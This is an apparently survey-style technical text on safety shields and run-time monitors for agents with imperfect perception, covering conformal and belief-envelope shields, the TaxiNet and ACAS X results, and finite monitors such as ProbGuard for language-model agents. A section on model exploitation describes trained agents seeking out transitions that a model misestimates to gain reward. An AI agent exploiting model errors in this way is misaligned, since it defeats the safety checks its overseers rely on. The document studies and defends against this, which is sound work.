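Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration images that the network did not see during training. The program scores how badly the network did on each image, for example as one minus the probability it gave to the correct class, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With *N* images and an allowed error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 825 images and 95% confidence, this is the 785th lowest score. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the cutoff.

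The method works for any network and any distribution of images, but it requires the calibration images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive images from a moving vehicle usually violate this condition because each depends on where the vehicle was a moment earlier.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) describe the usual workaround in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. The designer calibrates each time step separately on complete recorded runs, then combines the steps with a union bound. To be 95% confident in all 20 steps together, the designer needs 99.75% confidence at each, which takes at least 399 recorded runs and makes the error bounds very loose.

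Geng and colleagues get tighter bounds by calculating a separate one for each region of the state space. Perception error often depends more on the state than on time, since a camera image may blur at high speed and a laser beam may bounce off a wall at certain angles. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these regional bounds gave much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that varied only with time.

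### Two ways the deployment can differ from the data

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two ways the data can become unrepresentative. In a control-based shift, the agent visits different states from those in the data, but the error rates in each state stay the same. In a deployment shift, the error rates themselves change.

The TaxiNet table shows the effect of a control-based shift. The network reports the correct position for 62% of the images overall. If an aircraft spent equal time in all five positions, this accuracy would fall to about 50%, even though no entry in the table would change. The drop would not affect a shield that uses the individual rows, not the overall figure.

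A conformal set's guarantee is an average over all the states in the calibration data. Only 3.6% of the TaxiNet images show an aircraft at the far left, so a predictor could leave the true position out of its set for every one of them and still include it 95% of the time overall. If a new controller let the aircraft drift left more often, the sets would miss the true position much more often than the guarantee allows. Some versions of conformal prediction correct for certain shifts of this kind, but the shield described below does not use them.

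Fog or a dirty lens would cause a deployment shift by changing the rows of the table. Scarbro and Mangal present intervals as a protection against this, but they protect only against small changes. If the rate of far-left images reported as "centre" rose from 38% to 42%, it would still be inside the interval from 33% to 43%. At 60%, it would be outside, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The width of the interval depends on how many images the designer collected, not on how much the weather varies. Collecting more images in sunshine would narrow the interval, so a smaller change caused by fog could fall outside it.

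### Tracking which states are possible

The most cautious of the three shields ignores probabilities altogether. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, keep a set B of all the states the system might be in. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce o }.

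The shield permits an action only if the agent can remain safe starting from every set of possible states that could result. This is the safety game again, played on sets of states. Probabilities do not matter because zero overall risk means zero risk from each possible state, however unlikely.

The shield therefore needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the specification only requires the agent to avoid certain states, the model may include transitions that cannot actually occur, just as it may when the state is visible. If the agent must also eventually reach a goal, the list of transitions has to be exact.

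Remembering the set also gives the agent a way to reduce its uncertainty. In one test task, the agent has to evade a moving robot that it can see only at close range. When the shield blocks two directions because the robot might be there, the agent can scan its surroundings, which shrinks the set and may unblock those directions.

Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes each. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 training episodes included a violation, compared with none under the shield. Telling the agent which states were possible, without blocking any actions, did not prevent violations. When Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, a sudden removal led to 1,867 violations during the rest of training, while a gradual one led to 27.

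In these tasks, the observations rule out enough states for the shield to be useful, but in TaxiNet they do not. According to the tables, the reading "centre, pointing straight ahead" can come from any of the 15 states. The aircraft might be far left and pointing left, where only a right turn is safe, or far right and pointing right, where only a left turn is safe. Unless earlier readings have ruled out one of these two states, the shield has to block all three actions. When Scarbro and Mangal computed this shield for their version of TaxiNet, they found no set of states from which a safe strategy existed, even though they made the problem easier by treating errors missing from the data as impossible.

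### Permitting what is safe for the whole predicted set

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues starts with an ordinary shield Ω, which lists the permitted actions for an agent that can see its state. It then permits only the actions that Ω allows in every state in the predicted set:

permitted actions = the intersection of Ω(s) over all s in the predicted set.

Suppose an image yields the set "left or far left" for position and "straight ahead" for heading. The shield blocks turning left, which is safe from "left" but not from "far left", and allows going straight, which is safe from both. Unlike the shield that tracks possible states, this one can ignore unlikely states. But it uses only the current image, so an earlier clear view of the centre line does not help it interpret a later ambiguous one.

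Scarbro and colleagues could not prove that a permitted action is safe with at least 95% probability whenever the set contains the true state with 95% probability. They explain that their calibration data come from an agent without a shield, but the guarantee would have to cover the states that a shielded agent visits. This difference is a control-based shift. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

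The shield was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that follows a taxiway line, with 5,500 camera images. Raising the confidence level made the predicted sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95% confidence, it seldom got stuck and completed more runs than a robot whose shield treated the network's estimate as the true state, but at higher confidence levels it completed fewer.

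### Updating a belief

A belief is a probability for each state, given everything the agent has done and observed. It keeps more information than a set, because it distinguishes a state with a probability of 49% from one with a probability of 0.01%. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / K,

where the sum runs over all states s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and K is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where the system is after the action, and multiplying by Z favours the states that would often produce the observation.

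Suppose a stationary aircraft is equally likely to be at the centre or the far left, and the network reports "centre". According to the table, the network gives this reading with probability 84.2% when the aircraft is at the centre and 38.2% when it is at the far left. The probability that the aircraft is at the far left therefore drops from 50% to 0.382 / (0.382 + 0.842), or 31%. A second "centre" reading lowers it to 17%.

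The second update assumes that the new reading is independent of the first, given the state. If a shadow across the line caused the first error, the second image contains the same shadow and adds almost no information, so the probability should have stayed near 31%. A shield that updates its belief with every frame could become confident in a wrong position within a second. The confusion matrix doesn't show whether errors persist from one frame to the next, because it counts them one image at a time.

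The shield again uses Ω to choose actions. For each action, it adds up the probabilities it assigns to the states where Ω allows that action, and permits the action if the total is at least a threshold β. With a threshold of 0.9, there must be at least a 90% probability, according to the shield's belief, that it would permit the action if it could see the state.

### Bounding every belief the data allow

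Errors in frequency estimates carry over to any belief calculated from them. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use an interval POMDP, which gives lower and upper limits for each estimated probability. Because a single history is now consistent with many beliefs, the shield permits an action only if it reaches the threshold under all of them.

Their worked example has two states, and the system stays in whichever one it is in. The shield's current belief in state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor has two possible readings, A and B, with these probabilities:

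| State | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The probabilities in each row must add up to 1, which narrows the intervals. In state 1, reading B has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, so reading A must have a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. In state 2, the same reasoning gives 0.2 to 0.4 for reading A.

Now the sensor reports A. If *b* is the old belief in state 1, and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of reading A in the two states, the new belief is

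b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂).

This is lowest when *b* and w₁ are as small as possible and w₂ is as large as possible:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13, or about 0.538.

The opposite choices give the highest value:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 = 27/31, or about 0.871.

If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it, because the true belief in state 1 might be as low as 0.538. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a belief of 0.727 and permit the action. The shield that tracks possible states would block it at any threshold, since no reading rules out state 2.

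Contradictory readings can make the range much wider. If the sensor reports B next, the belief in state 1 could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.77. Part of this width arises because the method deliberately lets the error rates change from step to step within their intervals. The lower limit requires state 1 to produce reading A with probability 0.7 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. If the rates were unknown but constant, the range would be 0.20 to 0.66. Letting them vary covers changing conditions and means the shield doesn't have to recalculate its whole history at every step.

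With more than two states, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal instead keep a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state, and call the region within these limits a belief envelope. To find each new limit, they replace the products of unknowns in the update with looser linear constraints, then solve a linear optimisation problem. The envelope contains every belief consistent with the intervals, and possibly others, so it is an over-approximation.

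### Failing and getting stuck

Scarbro and Mangal compared their envelope shield with four others on TaxiNet:

- The single-belief shield updates one belief, using frequency estimates.
- The sampling shield tracks up to 500 beliefs drawn from the range that the intervals allow, so it can miss the worst one.
- The latest-reading shield calculates a belief from the current observation alone.
- The possible-states shield is the one from Carr and colleagues.

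All five shields restricted the same agent, which had learned to taxi without a shield. When a shield blocked the agent's choice, a random permitted action replaced it. Each test consisted of 200 runs of up to 20 steps, and at the start of each run, error rates were drawn at random from the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine thresholds between 0.5 and 0.95 and reported, for each shield, the one with the fewest failures.

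| Shield | Threshold | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Sampling | 0.95 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Single-belief | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Latest-reading | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Possible-states | none | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The last two shields had the fewest failures, but only because they stopped almost every run. Of the shields that let some aircraft finish, the envelope shield failed least often. When an optimiser chose the error rates within the intervals to maximise failures, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%.

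The advantage of 10 percentage points is probably real but may be overstated. With 200 runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the two failure rates overlap, at 20% to 32% and 29% to 43%. Choosing the best of nine thresholds after the fact also favours lucky results. The envelope shield failed in 34% of runs at the stricter threshold of 0.95, which suggests that chance contributed to its 25.5% at 0.90. A further set of tests varied the confidence level of the intervals. Under the optimiser's error rates, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the envelope shield, which got stuck in 19.5% of those runs, and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, which got stuck in 0.5%.

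The choice between the single-belief shield and the envelope shield therefore depends on how bad it is to get stuck. With a threshold of 0.90 in the main experiment, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs and got stuck in 1%. The other 63% finished safely, more than under any other shield. If a stuck aircraft can stop and call its crew, the envelope shield's lower failure rate matters more than those extra completed runs. Neither shield is close to what an airport would accept. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the remaining failures mainly to the network, whose readings often leave several states plausible.

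The envelope's benefit also depends on the task. In a grid world where 50 states share only three observations, it reduced failures from 16% to 5.5% but got stuck in 80.5% of runs, compared with 52.5% for the single-belief shield. In a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identifies the state, every shield that could run failed in at most 1.5% of runs and never got stuck. The envelope was too slow to compute for that task and for another with 344 states. On TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, while the single-belief shield took about 9 microseconds.

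Scarbro and Mangal included the conformal shield in a separate experiment. This shield needs predicted sets, which the original TaxiNet data lack, so they took the perception data for all the shields from the earlier study with the simulated robot. The results cannot be compared directly with those in the previous table.

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
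| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope | threshold 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single-belief | threshold 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At 99.5% confidence, the predicted sets are so large that they often contain states that need opposite actions. At 95%, the sets are small enough to leave the robot a permitted action, but they omit the true state too often. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 sets in a run contained the true state would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. Unlike the belief shields, the conformal shield cannot use earlier readings to correct such a mistake. Scarbro and Mangal tested only three confidence levels, so a level between 95% and 99% might have given a better compromise.

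### Why the proved bound is so much lower than the observed safety

Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee for the envelope shield over a run of H steps. Suppose that whenever the system is in a safe state and takes an action allowed by Ω, it remains safe with a probability of at least γ. Then, if the true error rates lie within their intervals,

probability of staying safe for H steps ≥ (βγ)^H.

At each step, Ω allows the chosen action with a probability of at least β, and an allowed action keeps the system safe with a probability of at least γ. Multiplying these probabilities over the steps gives the bound. It shrinks with the length of the run in the same way as the bound for a fixed risk limit at every step, but here the risk comes from mistaking the state. In the TaxiNet model, γ is 1 because Ω allows only actions that are certain to keep the aircraft safe.

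With a threshold of 0.90 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is 0.9^20, or 0.122. In the experiment, the aircraft avoided failure in 0.745 of the runs. The two figures are compatible, since the first is only a lower limit, but the gap is large for several reasons:

- The proof assumes that every action only just reaches the threshold. In practice, the shield is often much more than 90% sure. A constant risk of about 1.5% per step would be enough to produce the observed result, compared with the 10% that the proof allows.
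- The shield's own estimate is pessimistic, because it takes the worst belief in an envelope that is larger than necessary. On TaxiNet, the envelope's lowest estimate for an action was on average about 5 percentage points below the lowest that Scarbro and Mangal found by sampling beliefs.
- The proof counts every action that Ω forbids as an immediate failure. Some of these actions only might cause one, and the aircraft may get away with it.
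- Runs that got stuck count as having avoided failure. They made up 21.5% of the total, and an aircraft that has stopped takes no further risks.

Raising the threshold improves the guarantee slowly. A threshold of 0.95 guarantees only a 0.358 probability of staying safe over 20 steps. Guaranteeing 99% would take a threshold of about 0.9995, which actions would rarely meet with TaxiNet's error rates. Better perception would help more than a tighter proof, because the shield could then use a high threshold without blocking almost every action.

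## How do errors in the model become unsafe decisions, and how can they be detected?

A model that overestimates risk makes the agent lose some reward, but one that underestimates risk lets the shield permit actions that cause harm, sometimes many steps later.

### How one missing transition clears earlier states

Suppose the track slopes down from the 1 m mark, so a cart beyond it may slide up to 30 cm forward at every step, whichever action it takes. Both actions in cell 2 can then end in the forbidden cell 3, so the first round of the safe-set calculation removes cell 2. A cart in cell 1 may slide into cell 2, so the second round removes cell 1 and leaves only cell 0.

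Suppose the designer forgets one transition, the slide from cell 2 to cell 3 under "stay". Cell 2 then appears to have a safe action, so the calculation removes nothing.

| Cell | Permitted with the correct table | Permitted with one transition missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | stay, go |
| 1 | none | stay, go |
| 2 | none | stay |

A cart at 0.5 m is now allowed to drive onto the slope, from where it can slide into the forbidden stretch. The unsafe decision was "go" in cell 0, even though the table's entry for that action is correct.

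How many states a modelling error affects depends on how much control the agent has. On the level track, the cart can always stop, so if the model omits the possible move from cell 2 to cell 3 under "go", only the actions permitted in cell 2 change.

### How small errors in probability add up

Errors in the model's probabilities cause harm gradually. The usual measure of the error at one step is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true one for any set of next states. It equals ½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|, where p(s′) is the true probability of next state s′ and q(s′) is the model's. Suppose this distance is at most *e* for every state and action.

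Take any event that depends on the first H steps of a run, such as a crash, and any strategy for choosing actions. Now imagine a series of hybrid systems. Hybrid 0 follows the model throughout, hybrid 1 follows the real system for one step and the model after that, and so on up to hybrid H, which follows the real system throughout. Hybrids *k* and *k* + 1 differ only in step *k* + 1. They arrive at that step with the same probabilities, and they follow the same rules after it, so any given next state leads to the event with the same probability in both. The different step can therefore change the probability of the event by at most *e*. Getting from hybrid 0 to hybrid H takes H such changes, so

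|true probability − model's probability| ≤ H · e.

With an *e* of 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is 0.1, so if the computed crash risk is 1%, the real risk could be as high as 11%. The bound that Zacchia Lun and colleagues use for systems without actions, 1 − (1 − e)^H, is slightly lower, at 9.5%. A drone would reach this bound if its model treated each flight as free of risk but one flight in a thousand actually crashed, because its chance of crashing during 100 attempted flights would be 9.5%.

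The distance *e* can be larger than the error in any single entry. If the probabilities of ten next cells are each wrong by 0.001, half of them too high and half too low, *e* is 0.005 and the limit for 100 steps is 0.5.

To keep the extra risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, *e* must be at most 0.00001. Under the Clopper-Pearson formula, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a single unseen transition falls to that level only after about 369,000 trials in which the transition never occurs. A shield that treats frequency estimates as exact doesn't account for this error, which is why such shields missed their safety requirements in experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

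### A correct table for the wrong cart

Every entry in the original cart's table is correct for an empty cart. But suppose a loaded cart travels 1.2 m on "go" and the model omits the load. The shield then permits "go" for a loaded cart at 1.9 m, and the cart ends at 3.1 m. The same accident happens from any position between 1.8 and 2 m, and an engineer who tests only empty carts will never see it.

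Learning the probabilities from mixed records does not solve the problem. If one cart in twenty is loaded and the carts are spread evenly over cell 1, "go" fails in 1% of the records. A shield with a 2% risk limit would permit it, even though the true risk is zero for an empty cart and 20% for a loaded one. The load stays the same throughout a run, so the same few carts make all the dangerous moves.

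The designer can add the load to the state, which doubles the number of states but lets the shield block "go" in cell 1 only when the cart is loaded. The designer can instead list the outcomes for loaded and empty carts together in the table. This needs no load sensor, but it blocks "go" in cell 1 for empty carts too.

### Wrong labels and late readings

If the forbidden stretch begins at 2.8 m but the model places its start at 3 m, the shield enforces the wrong boundary even though all the transitions are correct. On the original 1 m grid, this mistake is harmless for a cart that starts in cell 0 or 1. The shield permits "go" only below 2 m, so the cart never gets past 2.6 m. On the 0.2 m grid, the shield permits "go" up to 2.4 m, and a cart at 2.3 m stops at 2.9 m, inside the forbidden stretch. A designer who refines a grid to recover lost performance should therefore recheck the labels,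 because the coarser grid's extra margin may have hidden errors in them.

A late reading has the same effect as a perception error, since the shield looks up the wrong row of a correct table. If readings arrive one step late, the shield still has the reading of 1.9 m after the cart has moved from there to 2.5 m, so it permits another "go" and the cart ends at 3.1 m. If the designer knows about the delay, the shield can allow for it by permitting only actions that are safe in every cell the last command could have led to. After "go" in cell 1, the cart could be in cell 1 or 2, and only "stay" is permitted in both.

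### Choosing a fallback action

A system can get stuck because the model is correct and no action meets the risk limit, in which case it makes sense to take the action with the lowest computed risk. But a system can also get stuck by entering a state that the model had ruled out. The model's ranking of the remaining actions is then less trustworthy, because the model was just wrong about how the system got there.

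A fixed emergency action removes the need for the ranking, but the action itself must be checked. "Stay" is a good fallback on the level track but a poor one on the slope. Braking protects a car from an obstacle ahead, but a model that omits the traffic behind cannot be used to verify that braking is safe. The fallback also determines how early the shield has to act. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop, so an alarm 50 m from the obstacle comes too late.

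In the shields of Zhu and colleagues, the fallback is the simple program that the safety proof covers, so it always works as long as the shield predicts the next state correctly.

### Do learning agents seek out the errors?

A model may be wrong in so few places that a randomly acting agent rarely encounters them, but a common worry is that an agent trained for reward will encounter them much more often. The evidence comes mainly from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and then plans or trains inside it. Researchers in that field call the problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to get high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

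An optimiser compares many strategies by their predicted reward, so it tends to select those whose reward the model overestimates. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that a new strategy relies on the model's predictions at the states that strategy visits, which can differ from the states in the training data.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one strategy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that, for finite MDPs, if the strategies being compared include every small variation on some randomised strategy, any model whose ranking of them differs at all from the real one is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all strategies are equally good. The result also holds when only nearly optimal strategies are compared.

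The theorem shows that a wrong ranking exists, but the mistake could be tiny, and a learning algorithm might never come across it. The paper therefore also derives a "safe horizon". Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the total variation distance is at most δ. Then the model and reality cannot disagree about two strategies by more than ε each, as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

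H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

When δ is 0.001 and ε is 1, this is about 33 steps. With a horizon of 100 steps, the disagreement can reach about 9 points out of 100.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent has to cross a wall through a narrow gap with a strong downward wind. Every successful route passes through the gap, but data from a random policy covered it so poorly that the learned simulator got the wind there wrong. In another experiment, the researchers trained simulators on a million steps of real experience and then trained new policies entirely inside them. Policies trained in a standard simulator failed in three of four control tasks. When the simulator's training data came from places where the model was most wrong, the policies came close to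 the best possible performance in all four.

Exploitation would produce these failures, but they could also have occurred because the standard simulators were poor wherever the task required accuracy. The experiment did not measure how often trained and random agents encountered errors.

Other experiments found little exploitation. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compared a policy's returns in the learned model with those in the real environment and concluded that the policy was not exploiting the model. It attributes this to short simulated runs, which give errors less room to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also found only small differences, in 30 test episodes of one task, and suggests that this was due to a short horizon and replanning at every step.

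A shield rechecks the state at every step, but it lacks the other protection, a short horizon, because its safety game counts a state as safe only if the agent can stay safe forever.

None of these experiments involved a shield, and a shielded agent is usually in a different position. It earns its reward in the environment and uses the shield's model only as a filter, so an error does not make an action look more rewarding. Whether the agent seeks out the error then depends on its training:

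- If it trains in the real environment and accidents cost it reward, it will tend to learn to avoid the places where the shield fails, after some accidents.
- If accidents cost it nothing because the designer relied on the shield, it has no reason to avoid those places, and it will seek them out if they lie on a rewarding route.
- If it trains in a simulator with the same error as the shield, it can come to depend on a dangerous action without ever having an accident. An agent rewarded for distance in a simulator of empty carts will learn to choose "go" at 1.9 m, and will do the same with a loaded cart.

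A random agent like the one Brorholt and colleagues used is probably a harder test for a shield than a trained agent whose training punished accidents. In the other two cases the trained agent could be the harder test, so it makes sense to test the shield with both.

### What a million clean runs establish

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper bound of about 5.3/*n* on the failure rate, with 99% confidence. A million clean runs therefore give a bound of about 5 in a million, which matches the 99.9995% safety that Brorholt and colleagues report for three of their tasks. They report 99.9999% for the bouncing ball, but supporting that figure would take about 5.3 million clean runs, and they describe only a million.

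Tests on this scale are practical only in simulation, because a million two-minute runs with a real ball would take almost four years. But simulated tests cannot detect failures caused by things the simulator leaves out.

The limit also applies only to the agent that the engineers tested. Suppose a shield fails only after one particular sequence of 20 moves, and the agent has two permitted actions at each step. An agent that chooses at random follows that sequence in about one run in a million, so there is about a 38% chance that a million test runs will show no failure. A trained agent that always takes a route containing the sequence would fail in every run.

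One remedy is to train an agent to look for errors. Dann and colleagues reward a data-collecting agent for reaching states where the model's predictions are wrong. They prove that the model's worst error in predicting any strategy's performance is at most proportional to the total prediction error that the best such agent can collect. In the task with the wall, the early rounds of this search concentrated on the windy area in front of the gap. A similar agent could test a shield by searching for transitions missing from its table. This would be safest in a more detailed simulator, because the agent steers towards situations that the model gets wrong.

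### Comparing predictions with what happens

A run-time monitor checks the model against the real system as the system runs. The simplest kind records the current cell c, the action a and the next cell, and raises an alarm if the next cell is not in Post(c, a). One such observation proves that the table is incomplete or that a sensor has misread a cell.

The alarm's usefulness depends on when it comes. Suppose a loaded cart starts in cell 0 and takes "go" whenever the shield permits it.

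| Starting position | What happens | Alarm from a monitor that compares cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 m | stops safely in cell 2 after two moves | none |
| 0.6 to 0.8 m | enters the forbidden stretch on the second move | at the accident |
| 0.8 to 1 m | jumps from cell 0 to cell 2 on the first move | in time |

A cart starting at 0.7 m moves to 1.9 m and then to 3.1 m. The first move takes it from cell 0 to cell 1, which the table allows, so the monitor raises no alarm before the accident. A monitor that compared the cart's exact position with the predicted 1.3 m would have detected the error after one move. Giving the monitor more precise predictions than the shield uses therefore helps it detect errors earlier.

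Wrong probabilities take much longer to detect, because no single outcome contradicts them. Suppose the model gives an action a 0.1% chance of failure and the true figure is 0.2%. Over 10,000 uses, the model predicts about 10 failures, but about 20 occur. An alarm set to go off at 16 failures would detect the error 84% of the time, and would go off 5% of the time if the model were right. The failures have already happened by then, but a monitor that tracks harmless outcomes, such as how far the wind pushes a drone off course, can collect the same kind of evidence without waiting for crashes.

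This kind of monitor cannot detect a wrong label, because a cart that enters the unlabelled part of the forbidden stretch moves as the model predicts. The designer needs a separate source of information about where harm occurs, such as a collision sensor or an inspection of the track.

After an alarm, the system can switch to its fallback and the designer can repair the model. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes a similar routine for learned robot models, in which engineers collect more real data and retrain the model whenever they find it inaccurate. The shield of Waga and colleagues rebuilds its model regularly during training. Rebuilding the model can stop the agent from repeating an accident but often cannot prevent the first one.

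### Checking ACAS X against a second model

Building a second model in a different way can reveal an error that the shield and its simulator share. The most extensive example concerns ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. It tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either, to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Its advice comes from a large table of scores computed from a discretised MDP. ACAS X is not a shield, because it advises a pilot and balances safety against unnecessary alerts, but it depends on a finite model in much the same way.

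In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table against continuous equations of motion. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. A compliant pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, then climb at least that fast. The lowest possible flight path is therefore a parabola followed by a straight line. If the other aircraft, called the intruder, stays more than 100 ft below this path whenever it is within 500 ft horizontally, the advice is safe however the pilot complies. Jeannin and colleagues derived a safe region of this kind for each type of advice and proved the result with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions.

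They then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice there was not provably safe but some other advice was. With a three-second delay before the pilot responds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points.

The other 97.7% includes points at which no advice was provably safe. A longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counted such points separately, checking only the roughly 196 billion points at which no previous advice was in force. Depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot responds, it found 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%, and another 10.4 to 13.5 billion points without any provably safe advice, which correspond to a shield's stuck states.

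In one counterexample from 2015, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute, and an intruder 1,200 ft above it and 4,000 ft away is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass about 1,000 ft apart vertically. The table's advisory is not to climb. If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off in the intruder's path, and about 20 seconds later they pass within 67 ft. Investigators traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve them.

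In another counterexample, the advice comes late. Two aircraft are 17,500 ft apart and closing at 2,350 ft per second, so they will close the gap in about seven seconds, but the table gives no advice. If its advice one second later is to descend, and the pilot takes three seconds to respond, a near collision may already be unavoidable.

Many of the counterexamples were not real dangers, because ACAS X can issue new advice every second and the 2015 check assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever. The 2016 study therefore also looked for states in which later advice might be unable to correct the first. This reduced the count to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. In one of these states, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft higher and descending faster. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. After that,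 even the strongest instruction to descend would not get the aircraft clear of the intruder, and it is too late to climb. Climbing at the start would have worked.

The check of the table also has limits. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points, and an instruction can have the best score in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The two models are also not fully independent, because the figures for the pilot's delay and acceleration come from research behind the ACAS X design. If real pilots respond more slowly, both models could be wrong in the same way. The developers had also discovered one of the dangerous "do not climb" cases independently through simulation, so the second model was not the only way to find such errors.

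The proofs also assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) replaced this assumption with a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre within known limits, and proved conditions under which the pilot can always avoid a collision. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

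Researchers have studied neural-network controllers for ACAS Xu, a related system. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 verified properties, including one that the system should stay silent when an intruder is distant and much slower. But they still ask whether anyone can verify the safety of such a controller as a whole.

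In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were also discussing with the developers how to use the safe regions in flight. One option was to check the table's final advice against these regions and replace it with provably safe advice where necessary. This would add a shield to ACAS X, whose guarantee would hold as long as the aircraft and the pilot behaved as the continuous model assumes.

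## Can finite models be built for language-model agents?

Jeannin and colleagues could check the ACAS X table against the equations of motion that aircraft obey. A language-model agent usually works where no such equations exist. It calls software tools, clicks through websites or directs a household robot, and no formula gives the page that a shop's website will return after a click. There is also no meaningful distance between "the file exists" and "the file is gone", so a designer can't use a grid to divide the states into cells.

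The usual substitute is predicate abstraction. A predicate is a statement about the concrete state that is either true or false, such as "the stove is on". With *n* predicates, the abstraction map turns each concrete state into a list of *n* truth values, so there are at most 2^*n* abstract states. For agents that run code, *AutoSpec* (2026) gives examples such as whether a command is destructive and whether it involves a system file.

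What the abstraction can distinguish then depends entirely on the choice of predicates. A designer using a grid can recover lost detail by making the cells smaller, but a predicate such as "the command is destructive" cannot be refined this way. If no predicate records whether a backup exists, the model treats deleting a spare copy and deleting the only copy as the same event, however many runs the designer collects.

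### A Markov chain counted from recorded runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns a finite model of this kind. In their example, a household robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It starts cooking, and then someone asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. Nothing unsafe has happened when the robot leaves, but the risk grows the longer it stays away. ProbGuard works in five steps:

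1. Take the predicates from the safety rule. Here they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the agent is elsewhere and the limit has passed.
2. Record runs of the agent, translate each step into an abstract state and count the transitions. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%.
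3. Smooth the counts, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't automatically get a probability of zero.
4. For each abstract state, compute the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe state.
5. While the agent runs, look up this probability for the current state and intervene if it is below a threshold.

The model is a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities like an MDP but no choice of actions. If *n*ᵢⱼ of the *nᵢ* recorded transitions from state *i* led to state *j*, and *kᵢ* transitions from *i* are valid, the smoothed probability is

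P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

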